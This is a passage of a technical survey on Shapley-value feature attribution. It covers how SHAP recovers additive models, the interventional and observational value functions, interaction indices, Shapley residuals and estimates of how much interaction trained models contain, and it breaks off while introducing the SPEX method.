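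Bordt and von Luxburg checked the recovery result on a trained model. They used Folktables Travel, a dataset of 133,549 people from 2016 census data for California. The task is to predict from ten personal characteristics whether someone's commute takes longer than 20 minutes. They trained a GAM without interactions using the InterpretML library and ran the default version of Kernel SHAP on its decision function. The decision function of such a classifier is the additive score from which the model computes a probability, so the theorem applies to the score but not to the probability.

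Bordt and von Luxburg plotted the GAM's curve for one feature, POWPUMA, a code for the area where a person works, together with the Kernel SHAP values of people in the test set. The curve was a step function, and the values lay "almost exactly" on it. Bordt and von Luxburg reported no numerical measure of the error and concluded that Kernel SHAP recovers the GAM "fairly precisely, at least in this simple example".

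The plot shows only one feature of one model, and the least-squares argument already makes close agreement likely, so the plot is best read as a check that the software behaves as the mathematics predicts. The steps make this check more informative than a smooth curve would, because a method that averaged over the neighbourhood of each point would blur them. Bordt and von Luxburg likewise conclude that Shapley values depend on the coordinates of the explained point and not on the model's behaviour close to it, and this seems to hold for the usual approximations too.

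### Why observational SHAP needs independence

The same proof works for observational SHAP if the features are independent, because fixing some features then leaves the distribution of the others unchanged and the two value functions coincide. With dependent features, the effect of fixing feature $j$ becomes

$$f_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)\mid x_S]+\sum_{i\notin S\cup\{j\}}\Big(\mathbb{E}[f_i(X_i)\mid x_{S\cup\{j\}}]-\mathbb{E}[f_i(X_i)\mid x_S]\Big).$$

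Dependence between features affects these differences in two ways. The features in $S$ may carry information about feature $j$, which changes the average in the second term. Feature $j$ may also carry information about features that are still unknown, and the final sum adds the resulting change in their expected contributions to feature $j$'s credit. Both effects vary with $S$, so the differences are no longer all equal.

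Bordt and von Luxburg's example of $f=x_1+x_2$, with standard normal features of correlation $\rho$, shows how recovery is lost. Because $\mathbb{E}[X_2\mid x_1]=\rho x_1$, the expected output is 0 with nothing fixed, $(1+\rho)x_1$ with $x_1$ fixed, $(1+\rho)x_2$ with $x_2$ fixed, and $x_1+x_2$ with both fixed. Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\Big[(1+\rho)x_1+\big(x_1+x_2-(1+\rho)x_2\big)\Big]=\Big(1+\frac{\rho}{2}\Big)x_1-\frac{\rho}{2}\,x_2,$$

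and the same formula with the features exchanged gives $\phi_2$. At $\rho=0.8$ and $x=(0,1)$, the results are:

| Method | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | 0 | 1 |
| Observational SHAP | −0.4 | 1.4 |

Both rows sum to the prediction, 1. Observational SHAP gives $x_1$ an attribution of −0.4, even though its component is zero at this point and $x_1$ is exactly at its average. If we learn $x_1=0$ first, the expected output does not change. If we learn $x_2=1$ first, the expected value of $x_1$ becomes 0.8 and the expected output becomes 1.8. Learning $x_1=0$ then lowers the expected output by 0.8, to 1. The attribution is the average of the two changes, 0 and −0.8. It correctly reflects that $x_1$ is lower than one would expect for someone with this $x_2$, but it does not describe what the function does with $x_1$.

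The effect can be larger when a component has a jump. In the step-and-square example, if $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, interventional SHAP at the point $(0.6,\,0.6)$ still gives the centred components, 0.5 for the step and 0.027 for the square. Under the observational value function, either feature alone determines the whole prediction, so each gets half the total, 0.263. These attributions don't show that the step accounts for nearly all of the deviation from the mean.

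Observational SHAP can recover an additive function even when the features are dependent. For example, if $x_1$ is symmetric around zero and $x_2$ equals $x_1$ or $-x_1$ with equal probability, then knowing one feature leaves the expected value of the other at zero, so observational SHAP recovers $x_1+x_2$. This result depends on the particular function and distribution. A guarantee for all additive functions needs a stronger condition, such as independence.

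### The dispute over value functions

Chen and colleagues describe the choice as one between attributions that are "true to the model" and "true to the data". Janzing and colleagues argue for the first on causal grounds. They note that computing interventional values does not require knowing how age and income influence each other in the world. Their argument concerns only the numbers the program receives as inputs, not the person's actual characteristics.

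Janzing and colleagues also compared the two kinds of Shapley values numerically. In one experiment, they drew random linear functions of three or ten jointly normal features, with some coefficients set to zero. In another, they repeatedly picked four of the 561 features in a dataset of smartphone movement recordings and fitted a linear model that predicted one from the other three. They measured errors against $w_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j])$ and concluded that the interventional values were better. But this expression is the interventional SHAP value of a linear function, so any error in the interventional values could only come from estimation. The experiments therefore illustrate how much the two kinds of values can differ, but give no basis for preferring one.

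Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They then computed observational Shapley values twice, first for these four features and then with body mass index added. Although the model did not use body mass index, that feature received credit because it correlates with the other features, and their importance fell. The observational attribution to age therefore depends on which unused variables an analyst includes. With interventional Shapley values, an unused feature gets zero, and adding it does not change the other attributions.

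Chen and colleagues also see a use for this behaviour. After someone removes a sensitive feature from a model, observational values can show whether the model still relies on it indirectly through correlated features. They acknowledge that an ordinary analysis of correlations could do the same.

The main objection to interventional SHAP is that it depends on the model's output for unrealistic inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, summarises Aas, Jullum and Løland's argument, made for risk management, that evaluating the model far from the data can produce implausibly large attributions for highly correlated features. *shapr* also warns that interventional values can mislead when features are highly dependent.

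For example, suppose two binary features always agree in the data, with half the cases at $(0,0)$ and half at $(1,1)$, and let $f=x_1+x_2$. At $(1,1)$, the interventional and observational methods both give each feature 0.5. Suppose the model's output at $(1,0)$ then changes from 1 to 11. No case in the data has this combination, so no prediction on the data changes. But the interventional attributions at $(1,1)$ become 3 and −2, because fixing $x_1=1$ and drawing $x_2$ from the data produces $(1,0)$ half of the time. The observational attributions stay at 0.5 each.

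The altered model is still additive on the data but not everywhere, so the recovery theorem no longer applies to it. If a model is additive at every input, unrealistic combinations of feature values do not prevent recovery, because each component still receives a value that occurs in the data. A GAM without interactions is additive everywhere by construction. A neural network that looks additive on real cases may not be additive elsewhere, so the objection is serious for such a model.

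Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, develops confidence intervals for the observational version but writes that it would be wrong to present that version as the only defensible one. In his view, the two versions estimate different quantities. Interventional values describe the effect of setting a feature, and observational values describe the information a feature carries about the prediction in the population the data come from.

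Gnasso illustrates the difference between observational and interventional importance with $f=2x_1+x_3$, where an unused feature $x_2$ has correlation 0.8 with $x_1$. He measures global importance, a feature's average share in reducing the squared error of the expected output over all cases, rather than the attribution for a single prediction. Alone, $x_2$ explains 64% of the variance of $2x_1$, or 2.56 out of 4, but it explains nothing more once $x_1$ is known. The observational importance of $x_2$ is the average of 2.56 and 0, which is 1.28, and its interventional importance is zero.

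In 60 simulated datasets of 500 cases, the observational method classified $x_2$ as important every time, and the interventional method did so in 5% of them. The observational 95% intervals for $x_1$ and $x_2$ contained the true value only 77% and 70% of the time, compared with at least 90% for the interventional intervals. Gnasso attributes this low coverage to strong correlation and reports that larger samples do not fix it at a correlation of 0.9. So observational values are hardest to estimate reliably when features are strongly correlated, which is also when they can differ most from interventional values.

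Practice is also divided. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* calls the observational version standard, but *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) notes that the most commonly used open-source packages rely on the interventional one. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) mainly uses observational values. The realistic inputs behind observational values do not necessarily make explanations more useful to people. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley methods in high-stakes settings, found that observational values significantly raised analysts' confidence without improving their accuracy.

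Changing the model can provide some of the advantages of observational values. In their gene simulation, Chen and colleagues replaced the sparse model with an elastic net, a linear model whose training penalty favours sharing weight among correlated features. Interventional values for this model worked about as well as observational values for the sparse one. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas estimating the quantities needed for the observational values took six hours on a laptop. They also suggest rewriting models in terms of independent underlying factors, for which interventional and observational values agree and the inputs stay realistic.

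The theorem is a reason to use interventional SHAP when the goal is to recover components. Bordt and von Luxburg regard it as a statistical reason, independent of the causal argument made by Janzing and colleagues. It is a weak reason for someone who wants to know what a feature reveals about the prediction, because the components of $f$ do not contain that information.

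## What Shapley values do with interactions

The proof that interventional SHAP recovers additive functions does not apply when features interact. The Shapley formula still returns one number per feature, but that number combines the feature's own component with a share of every interaction that involves it.

### Equal division

Take any value function that yields proper components $f_S$, such as the interventional one. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

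$$\phi_i(x)=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{f_S(x_S)}{|S|}=f_i(x_i)+\frac12\sum_{j\neq i}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)+\dots+\frac1d\,f_{1\dots d}(x).$$

A feature's Shapley value is the sum of its own component, half of each two-feature interaction that contains it, a third of each three-feature interaction, and so on.

The value $v(S)$ is the total of all components whose features are all fixed. The Shapley formula is linear in $v$, so we can divide up each component separately and add the results. Suppose we fix the features in random order and follow a three-feature component $f_{123}$. It adds nothing to the expected output until we fix the last of its three features, and then it adds its whole value, so that last feature gets all the credit in this order. Each of the three comes last in a third of all orders, so each receives a third of the component on average. Fixing any other feature doesn't change what this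 component adds, so other features get no share of it.

Bordt and von Luxburg trace the formula to Grabisch's 1997 work in game theory and note that several researchers later rediscovered variants of it. The formula also accounts for the observational SHAP values of $x_1+x_2$ with correlated features, where each feature receives half of the unneeded interaction $-\rho(x_1+x_2)$.

Consider $f=x_1x_2$ at the point $(0.9,\,0.1)$, with independent features uniform on $[0,1]$. From the decomposition of the product given earlier, the one-feature components are $0.5\times0.9-0.25=0.2$ and $0.5\times0.1-0.25=-0.2$. The interaction is $(0.9-0.5)(0.1-0.5)=-0.16$. The Shapley values are therefore

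$$\phi_1=0.2-0.08=0.12,\qquad \phi_2=-0.2-0.08=-0.28.$$

The Shapley values sum to $-0.16$, the prediction of 0.09 minus the average of 0.25. Averaging over the orders in which the features can be fixed gives the same values. For example, fixing $x_1$ raises the expected output by 0.2 if it is fixed first and by 0.04 if it is fixed second, for an average of 0.12.

The attribution to $x_1$ now depends on $x_2$. At $x_1=0.9$ it ranges from 0.1 when $x_2=0$ to 0.3 when $x_2=1$, so a plot of many cases shows a band instead of a single curve. Bordt and von Luxburg observe that plots of SHAP values for real models often show points scattered around a general trend. The scatter comes from the share of each interaction that is included in a feature's attribution.

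### Misleading zeros

A feature's own component and its share of an interaction can cancel. Let

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2-0.25\,x_1,$$

with independent features uniform on $[-1,1]$. Both features average zero, so the component of $x_1$ is $-0.25\,x_1$, the component of $x_2$ is zero, and the interaction is $x_1x_2$. At $(1,\,0.5)$ feature 1 gets $-0.25$ from its own component and $0.25$ from the interaction, so its attribution is zero. Yet the slope in $x_1$ at this point is $x_2-0.25=0.25$, and moving $x_1$ from 1 to its average would remove the entire difference between the prediction and the mean output.

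The same cancellation occurs whenever $x_2=0.5$. The output is then $0.25\,x_1$, so it varies only with $x_1$, but $x_1$ always receives zero credit. All the credit goes to $x_2$, which is constant across these cases.

In an additive function, a SHAP value of zero means that the feature's component is at its average. When features interact, it may mean only that several effects add up to zero. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, in *Shapley Residuals* (2021), give an example in which this would hide discrimination. An algorithm admits applicants whose score $g+d-2dg$ is above zero, where $g$ is $-1$ for men and 1 for everyone else, and $d$ is 1 or $-1$ depending on the department. A woman who applies to the department with $d=1$ scores 0 and is rejected, while a man who applies there scores 2 and is admitted. If the two variables are independent and each averages zero, the woman's SHAP values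 for gender and department are both zero.

The problem also occurs in a trained model. Kumar and colleagues fitted a shallow decision tree that used the light level and the hour to predict whether an office was occupied. For a light level of 320 at hour 10, the tree predicted a 0.01 probability of occupancy, against an average of 0.24. Fixing the light level first raised the expected prediction by 0.16, but fixing it after the hour lowered the prediction by 0.24. The attribution to light is the average of these changes, $-0.04$, which makes light look almost irrelevant.

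*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) also proves that a feature relevant to a prediction can have a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant feature has a non-zero one. It concludes that Shapley values should be expected to mislead decision makers. The equal-division formula supports the narrower conclusion that a zero is ambiguous unless one knows that the feature does not interact with other features.

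### Different functions with the same attributions

A function of ten features can have 1,023 components besides the constant, and the Shapley values compress them into ten numbers. Many functions therefore lead to the same attributions at a given point. Kumar and colleagues compare

$$x_1+x_2+x_3\qquad\text{and}\qquad x_1+2x_2x_3$$

at $(1,1,1)$, with independent standard normal features. Both functions return 3, and in both cases every feature has a SHAP value of 1. In the second function, $x_2$ and $x_3$ have no components of their own and each gets half of an interaction worth 2. Raising $x_2$ by one unit adds 1 to the first function's output and 2 to the second's.

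Bordt and von Luxburg conclude that the Shapley values for a single prediction cannot show whether a model consists of one-feature effects or complicated interactions. Completeness implies that two functions with the same Shapley values at every point differ by at most a constant. Many explanations together can therefore reveal interactions, for example through the scatter in a plot, but an applicant who receives only the explanation of her own score does not have that information.

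### Attributing to groups of features

An obvious remedy is to give interactions their own scores. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) gives the example of a model that classifies text as positive or negative. The effect of "not" in "not good" should appear as an interaction between the two words, and if it does not, the model needs fixing.

An explanation of order $n$ assigns a number to every group of at most $n$ features. An explanation of order 2 contains 55 numbers for ten features and 465 for thirty. Researchers have proposed several such explanations, called interaction indices, and three of them reduce to ordinary Shapley values when $n=1$.

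**n-Shapley Values**, which Bordt and von Luxburg introduced, start from the older Shapley interaction index. For a pair of features, that index averages the difference

$$v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T)$$

over groups $T$ that contain neither feature. The weights come from treating the pair as a single player and placing it in a random order with the others. In terms of components, a group $S$ receives

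$$\Delta_S=\sum_{K\subseteq\{1,\dots,d\}\setminus S}\frac{f_{S\cup K}}{1+|K|}.$$

These numbers do not add up properly, because the values of the single features already sum to the whole difference between the prediction and the average. Adding the values for pairs would count some contributions twice. n-Shapley Values correct this with

$$\Phi^n_S=\sum_{\substack{K\subseteq\{1,\dots,d\}\setminus S\\|K|\le n-|S|}}B_{|K|}\,\Delta_{S\cup K},$$

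where the $B_k$ are the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that begins $1,-\tfrac12,\tfrac16,0,-\tfrac1{30}$. At order 2, this means subtracting half of each pair's value from both of its features. The original Shapley values remain easy to recover, since dividing the group values equally among their members gives them back.

**Shapley-Taylor**, the index of Dhamdhere and colleagues, gives a group with fewer than $n$ features exactly its component $f_S$, where $n$ is the order of the index. A group with $n$ features gets its component plus a share of every larger interaction that contains it. For instance, an interaction of four features contains six pairs, so at order 2 each pair receives a sixth of it.

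**Faith-Shap** extends the least-squares problem behind Kernel SHAP. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, look for numbers $E_L$, one for each group of at most $n$ features, that minimise

$$\sum_T k(T)\Big[v(T)-\sum_{L\subseteq T,\;|L|\le n}E_L\Big]^2 .$$

The weights $k(T)$ come from Kernel SHAP, and the fit must be exact when no features or all features are fixed. The numbers for the groups inside $T$ should add up, as closely as possible, to the expected output when the features in $T$ are fixed.

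### Recovery at order n

Bordt and von Luxburg proved that all three indices recover functions with interactions if the explanation has a high enough order. Let $f$ be a function of order at most $n$. Suppose the value function is interventional, or observational with independent features. Then n-Shapley Values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap of order $n$ all give

$$\Phi_S(x)=f_S(x_S)$$

for every non-empty group $S$ of at most $n$ features, where the $f_S$ are the components that belong to the value function. For $n=1$ this is the recovery theorem for additive functions.

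To prove this, it is enough to show that $f$ has no components with more than $n$ features, because each index gives a group its own component plus a weighted sum of those larger ones. We write $f$ as a sum of terms $g_T$ with at most $n$ features each, and take a group $S$ of more than $n$ features. Every $T$ leaves out some feature $i$ of $S$. The component $f_S$ is an alternating sum of $v(L)$ over the subsets $L$ of $S$. We can pair each $L$ that lacks $i$ with $L\cup\{i\}$. Fixing feature $i$ does not change the expected value of $g_T$, so $g_T$ contributes the same amount to both members of the pair, with opposite signs. These contributions cancel for every $T$, so $f_S$ is zero.

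This argument fails with the observational value function when features are dependent, because fixing $i$ can carry information about the features in $T$. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) finds a related difference for the Shapley-Taylor index. With the interventional value function, the index assigns zero to any feature that the function ignores, but with the observational one it can assign such a feature a nonzero value.

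In the earlier example of the misleading zero, all three indices at order 2 assign $-0.25$ to $x_1$, 0 to $x_2$ and 0.5 to the pair. For $x_1x_2$ at $(0.9,\,0.1)$, they assign 0.2, $-0.2$ and $-0.16$. The theorem guarantees only the components of the value function, so these values differ from the 0, 0 and 0.09 that someone might expect after writing the model as a single product.

### When the order is too low

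If $f$ contains interactions of more than $n$ features, the indices have to put them somewhere, and they disagree about where. Let $f=x_1x_2x_3x_4$, with independent features that average zero, and explain the prediction at $(1,1,1,1)$. The function has only one component, the interaction of all four features, which is worth 1. At order 2, the indices give:

| Index | Each feature | Each pair | Sum with one feature fixed | With two | With three | With all four |
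|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-Shapley Values | −0.25 | 0.33 | −0.25 | −0.17 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |

The last four columns add up the values for all features and pairs within the fixed group. The true expected output is 1 when all four features are fixed and 0 otherwise. Shapley-Taylor correctly gives single features zero but implies an output of 0.5 when three are fixed. Faith-Shap has the smallest weighted error overall, but it gives negative values to features that have no effect of their own. All three methods give pairs positive values, although no pair changes the expected output by itself.

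Tsai and colleagues criticise Shapley-Taylor for assigning all higher interactions to the largest groups it scores. In their example, each of eleven people earns nothing alone, and a group of $s\ge 2$ people earns $s-p\binom{s}{2}$. Each person in the group adds one unit, and each pair loses $p$ through lack of cooperation. One might want an index of order 2 to give each person about 1 and each pair about $-p$. With $p=0.2$, Faith-Shap gives 0.95 and $-0.191$. Shapley-Taylor gives zero everywhere, because a person alone earns nothing and all eleven together earn $11-0.2\times55=0$. With $p=0.1$, it gives the pairs positive values, although cooperation has diminishing returns.

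This example favours an index that fits groups of every size. Dhamdhere and colleagues instead wanted the number for a small group to describe an interaction of exactly that size. They acknowledge that the numbers for the largest groups mix several orders, and that a higher order of explanation reduces the mixing but makes the explanation longer. Shapley-Taylor is more suitable for finding exact components, if the reader ignores its top order. Faith-Shap is more suitable for predicting how the expected output changes as more features are fixed.

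For single features, Shapley values are the only attribution that satisfies linearity, symmetry, completeness and the rule that a feature with no effect gets zero. Tsai and colleagues point out that natural versions of these four axioms for groups of features allow more than one index. Shapley-Taylor becomes unique only with an additional axiom about how to distribute higher-order interactions, and Faith-Shap only with the requirement of a least-squares fit.

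### Is equal division arbitrary?

Dividing an interaction equally ignores the features' values. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows this for a product of $d$ independent features, each with mean zero, where every feature gets $f(x)/d$. At $(10,\,0.1)$, for instance, the product of two features is 1 and each gets 0.5, although one value is a hundred times the other.

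They also argue that people do not explain joint causes by dividing credit equally. In an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, a beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has one of two mutations. If we compare a beetle that has the first mutation and lives at that temperature with one that lacks the mutation and lives at a different temperature, the long wings are due entirely to the interaction, so equal division gives temperature and mutation half the credit each. Lipton holds that the temperature is the better explanation because long wings require it, whereas the other mutation could have replaced the first.

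Defenders of Shapley values can reply that rejecting equal division means giving up one of the four axioms. If we treat a single interaction as its own game, the payoff appears only when all its members are present. The members are therefore interchangeable, and symmetry gives them equal shares. Features outside the interaction have no effect and get zero. Completeness requires the shares to add up to the interaction, and linearity lets us add the results for all components.

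Kumar and colleagues question the linearity axiom, which they call additivity, citing a game theory textbook that describes it as "mathematically convenient" and less innocuous than the others. Without this axiom, a method could give zero to features that have no effect and divide the difference between the prediction and the average equally among the rest. In a linear model, that method would give every feature with an effect the same number, which is useless. Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values are just as uninformative for non-additive functions.

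For a pure product of features that average zero, Shapley values and the alternative rule both give each feature $f(x)/d$. The two can differ when the function also has one-feature components. For $x_1x_2$ at $(0.9,\,0.1)$ with features on $[0,1]$, the alternative rule gives each feature $-0.08$. The Shapley values are $0.12$ and $-0.28$, which differ because the first feature is above its average and the second is below.

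Frye, Feige and Rowat instead give up symmetry in their asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over some orders, such as those in which causes come before their effects. If $x_1$ always comes first in the product example, the attributions are 0.2 and $-0.36$, so $x_2$ receives the whole interaction. This is sensible if there is a reason for the order, but otherwise it replaces an equal division with an arbitrary one. Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a significant limitation.

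The axiomatic reply shows that equal division is consistent, but it concerns a game in which each feature is either fixed or not. Two features can be interchangeable in that game and still play very different roles in $f$, as the product at $(10,\,0.1)$ shows. The axioms therefore do not justify reading half of an interaction as the effect of one feature alone.

### Shapley residuals

In *Shapley Residuals*, Kumar and colleagues leave the Shapley values as they are and measure how much information about interactions those values lose. They represent each group of features as a corner of a $d$-dimensional cube. Each edge connects two groups that differ by one feature and is labeled with the change in expected output from fixing that feature. If feature $i$ does not interact with other features, every edge that adds $i$ has the same label, which is the Shapley value of $i$.

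To measure the departure from this situation, keep the numbers on the edges that add feature $i$ and set all others to zero. Then look for a game $v_i$, with $v_i(\emptyset)=0$, whose own edge numbers come as close as possible to these in the least-squares sense. The value of $v_i$ with all features fixed is the Shapley value $\phi_i$. The differences that remain on the edges form the Shapley residual of feature $i$,

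$$r_i=\nabla_i v-\nabla v_i,$$

where $\nabla_i v$ stands for the edge numbers kept for feature $i$ and $\nabla v_i$ for those of the fitted game. The residual is zero exactly when the feature has no interactions in the value function at the explained point.

In the misleading zero example, fixing $x_1$ changes the expected output by $-0.25$ or $+0.25$, depending on the order in which the features are fixed. The Shapley value is zero, but the residual has length 0.25, which shows that effects have cancelled. Adding the residuals of several features tests whether they interact with features outside the group. For $x_1+2x_2x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$, the residual of $x_1$ is zero. The residuals of $x_2$ and $x_3$ are nonzero but sum to zero, which shows that these two features interact only with each other.

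A non-zero residual indicates an interaction in the model if the value function is interventional, but with the observational value function, correlation between features can also produce a non-zero residual. For example, $x_1+3x_2$ is linear, but if its features are standard normal with correlation $\alpha$, its observational residuals at $(1,1)$ grow in proportion to $\alpha$.

Kumar and colleagues present residuals as a warning to accompany Shapley values, and acknowledge that practitioners may find residuals hard to interpret. They did not test whether people make better decisions with residuals. Calculating residuals exactly requires the expected output for every group of features, which limits the exact calculation to about 20 to 30 features.

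## How much interaction trained models contain, and whether it can be estimated

Shapley values recover the components of an additive function, and the interaction indices of order $n$ recover those of a function of order at most $n$. To rely on either guarantee, we need to know the order of the trained model. Sometimes we can tell from how the model is built. A GAM without interactions has order 1. A decision tree gives every leaf one value, and whether an input reaches a leaf depends only on the features tested on the path to it. A tree that tests at most three different features on any path therefore has order at most 3, and so does a sum of such trees.

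Most neural networks come with no useful limit on how many features can interact at once. We can test whether the effects of changing two features separately add up to the effect of changing both. Such tests can disprove a low limit but can't establish one, because they cover only the inputs we tried. Researchers therefore usually ask how much interaction a model contains instead of trying to prove a limit.

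### The average degree of interaction

Bordt and von Luxburg measure the amount of interaction by

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{S}|S|\,|f_S(X_S)|\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{S}|f_S(X_S)|\big]},$$

where $S$ runs over the non-empty groups of features and the $f_S$ are the components that belong to the interventional value function. The ratio is the average number of features in a component, with larger components counting for more. It is 1 for an additive function and at most $d$.

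When the average degree is close to 1, Shapley values are on average close to the one-feature components. Every interaction has at least two features, so if the average degree is $1+\delta$, interactions make up at most a share $\delta$ of the total component size. Shapley values split each interaction among its features, so the gaps between Shapley values and one-feature components, summed over all features, cannot exceed the total size of the interactions. For an average degree of 1.1, the summed gaps average at most a tenth of the total component size.

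The average degree depends on the data as well as the function. For $x_1x_2$ with independent features uniform on $[0,1]$, the two one-feature components have an average size of 0.125 each and the interaction has an average size of 0.0625, so the average degree is 1.2. If the features are uniform on $[-1,1]$, the one-feature components are zero and the average degree is 2. The order is 2 in both cases. A function can also have a low average degree and a high order, because a very small interaction of ten features hardly changes the average.

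### Four classifiers on four datasets

Bordt and von Luxburg compared a GAM without interactions, gradient-boosted trees, a random forest and a k-nearest-neighbour classifier. The boosted trees and the random forest each combine 100 decision trees. The k-nearest-neighbour classifier predicts from the labels of the $k$ training cases closest to the input.

| Dataset | What the classifier predicts | Cases | Features | $k$ |
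|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folktables Income | income above 50,000 dollars | 152,149 | 10 | 30 |
| Folktables Travel | commute longer than 20 minutes | 133,549 | 10 | 80 |
| German Credit | credit risk | 1,000 | 10 | 25 |
| Iris | whether a flower is of a given kind | 150 | 4 | 1 |

When each classifier's accuracy was plotted against its average degree of interaction, the GAM was fairly competitive with the others, though on the more complex datasets at least one model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate. The degree of interaction varied widely between classifiers, and a higher degree did not reliably improve predictions. The k-nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, had a very high degree but tended to be less accurate than the GAM.

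A k-nearest-neighbour model selects training cases by their distance in all features at once, so it creates interactions even if the pattern in the data has none. We therefore can't infer a model's order of interaction from how simple the data look or how well a GAM performs on them. Bordt and von Luxburg add that a k-nearest-neighbour prediction is easy to explain by showing the $k$ cases behind it. A model with a high degree of interaction can thus still be explained, even though Shapley values summarise it poorly.

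Bordt and von Luxburg used four datasets with at most ten features, which is a narrow basis for general claims about trained models. They kept the number of features small because they computed the expected output for every group of features, and ten features already have 1,024 groups.

### The checkerboard experiment

Even with few features, the components have to be estimated, because each one combines averages over the data. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this estimation on a function whose decomposition they knew, a checkerboard in $k$ dimensions with output 0 on white cells and 1 on black ones. On a chessboard, knowing only a square's column does not help predict its colour. Similarly, when the two colours alternate evenly along each axis in $k$ dimensions, the expected output stays at one half until all $k$ coordinates are fixed. The function therefore consists of a constant and a single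 interaction of $k$ features, equal to plus or minus one half.

They estimated all components for ten features, using between 100 and 1,000,000 samples for each expected output and repeating the estimates on five random datasets. With few samples, spurious lower-order components appeared. For $k=3$, these vanished as the sample grew, and the estimate became precise. For $k=7$, the estimates reliably showed a high-order interaction, but estimates of its magnitude remained imprecise at any reasonable sample size.

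A short calculation makes the difference between 3 and 7 plausible. With $N$ samples, each estimated expected output has a typical error of $0.5/\sqrt N$. The component of a group of $s$ features adds and subtracts $2^s$ such estimates. On the checkerboard their errors are uncorrelated, even if the same sample serves for every group, so the component's typical error is $2^{s/2}\times 0.5/\sqrt N$. Larger groups have larger errors, and there are many groups. Adding up the average sizes of all spurious components gives:

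| Samples | Spurious components, $k=3$ | Spurious components, $k=7$ | True interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.41 | 18.6 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 0.19 | 0.5 |

With a million samples, the spurious terms for $k=7$ still add up to more than a third of the true interaction.

The spurious terms have lower order because the order-$n$ theorem holds for any distribution of the data, including one that consists of 100 background cases. If every estimate uses the same background cases, a function of order 7 can't produce a component of eight features, however small the sample. For the same reason, sampling error can't make an additive model appear to have interactions, though it can distort the estimate of how much interaction a non-additive model has.

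Bordt and von Luxburg found the same pattern in the trained k-nearest-neighbour classifier for commuting times. For one person, they estimated the components with 500, 5,000 and all 133,549 training cases. The largest one-feature component was 0.236, 0.248 and 0.251, respectively. One four-feature component was 0.0045, −0.0030 and −0.0049, so the smallest sample gave it the wrong sign. With 500 cases, their plot of the decomposition showed spurious effects of four and five features. With 5,000, the plot looked almost the same as with all cases, although many small components were still inaccurate. Using all cases requires about 137 million model outputs for a single explanation.

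### Fitting an additive model

Measuring how much an additive model misses takes less computation than estimating the components. *InstaSHAP* recommends training a GAM on the same data as the original model. If the GAM easily matches the model's accuracy or reproduces its predictions, one can generally trust SHAP values on that dataset. If it does neither, either a better GAM is needed or SHAP is not a sufficient explanation.

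On a dataset of hourly demand for shared bicycles, a neural network had a normalised squared error of 6.6%, an additive model 17.4%, and a GAM with a few low-order interactions 6.2%. Much of the gap comes from the hour of the day, whose effect differs between workdays and weekends. On a second task, predicting which of seven kinds of tree covers a plot of land, the network was 80.4% accurate, the additive model 72.4%, and the GAM with interactions 82.2%. *InstaSHAP* attributes the gap in the second task to redundancy, because altitude and soil type are correlated. Correlation cannot be the whole explanation, because an additive model could fit an additive function of the features even if they were correlated.

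The gap was much larger for photographs of birds. Here the additive model summed contributions from separate image patches, and two other models allowed interactions within small blocks of neighbouring patches.

| Model | Accuracy, 200 species | Accuracy, 37 families |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network (ResNet-50) | 65.0% | 81.8% |
| Single patches | 33.2% | 53.7% |
| Blocks of 2 × 2 patches | 45.8% | 66.3% |
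| Blocks of 3 × 3 patches | 46.8% | 66.8% |

*InstaSHAP* takes this as strong evidence that SHAP oversimplifies the network, but acknowledges that a different additive architecture might close some of the gap. A failed fit is ambiguous because it may result from how the GAM was trained rather than from the form of the function.

A GAM that matches a model's accuracy can also mislead, because two equally accurate models can be different functions. The k-nearest-neighbour classifier is full of interactions, yet it would often pass the accuracy test because the GAM tended to predict better than it did. Fitting the GAM to the model's own predictions is a better test because it measures the distance between the two functions directly, though only where there are data. Interventional SHAP also evaluates the model on recombined cases, so one would have to compare the two functions there too.

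A perfect fit everywhere also does not guarantee recovery for observational SHAP, the version that *InstaSHAP* uses. *InstaSHAP* proves that SHAP answers every question about a class of functions correctly only if their observational decompositions contain no interactions. When features are correlated, this condition is stricter than additivity. For example, $x_1+x_2$ is additive but violates it.

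### Searching for a few interactions among many features

Text and images have hundreds of features, so nobody can estimate every component. A hundred words form about 79 million groups of at most five. The problem becomes manageable if only a few groups matter and a method can find them without trying each one. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) introduced such a method for language models. In one example, a review contains the words "never fails to impress", and the positive effect comes from "never" and "fails" together.

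The value function here is the model's output when some words remain and a placeholder replaces the others. Writing $v(S)$ for the output when the words in $S$ remain, we can express it as

$$v(S)=\sum_{T}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T).$$

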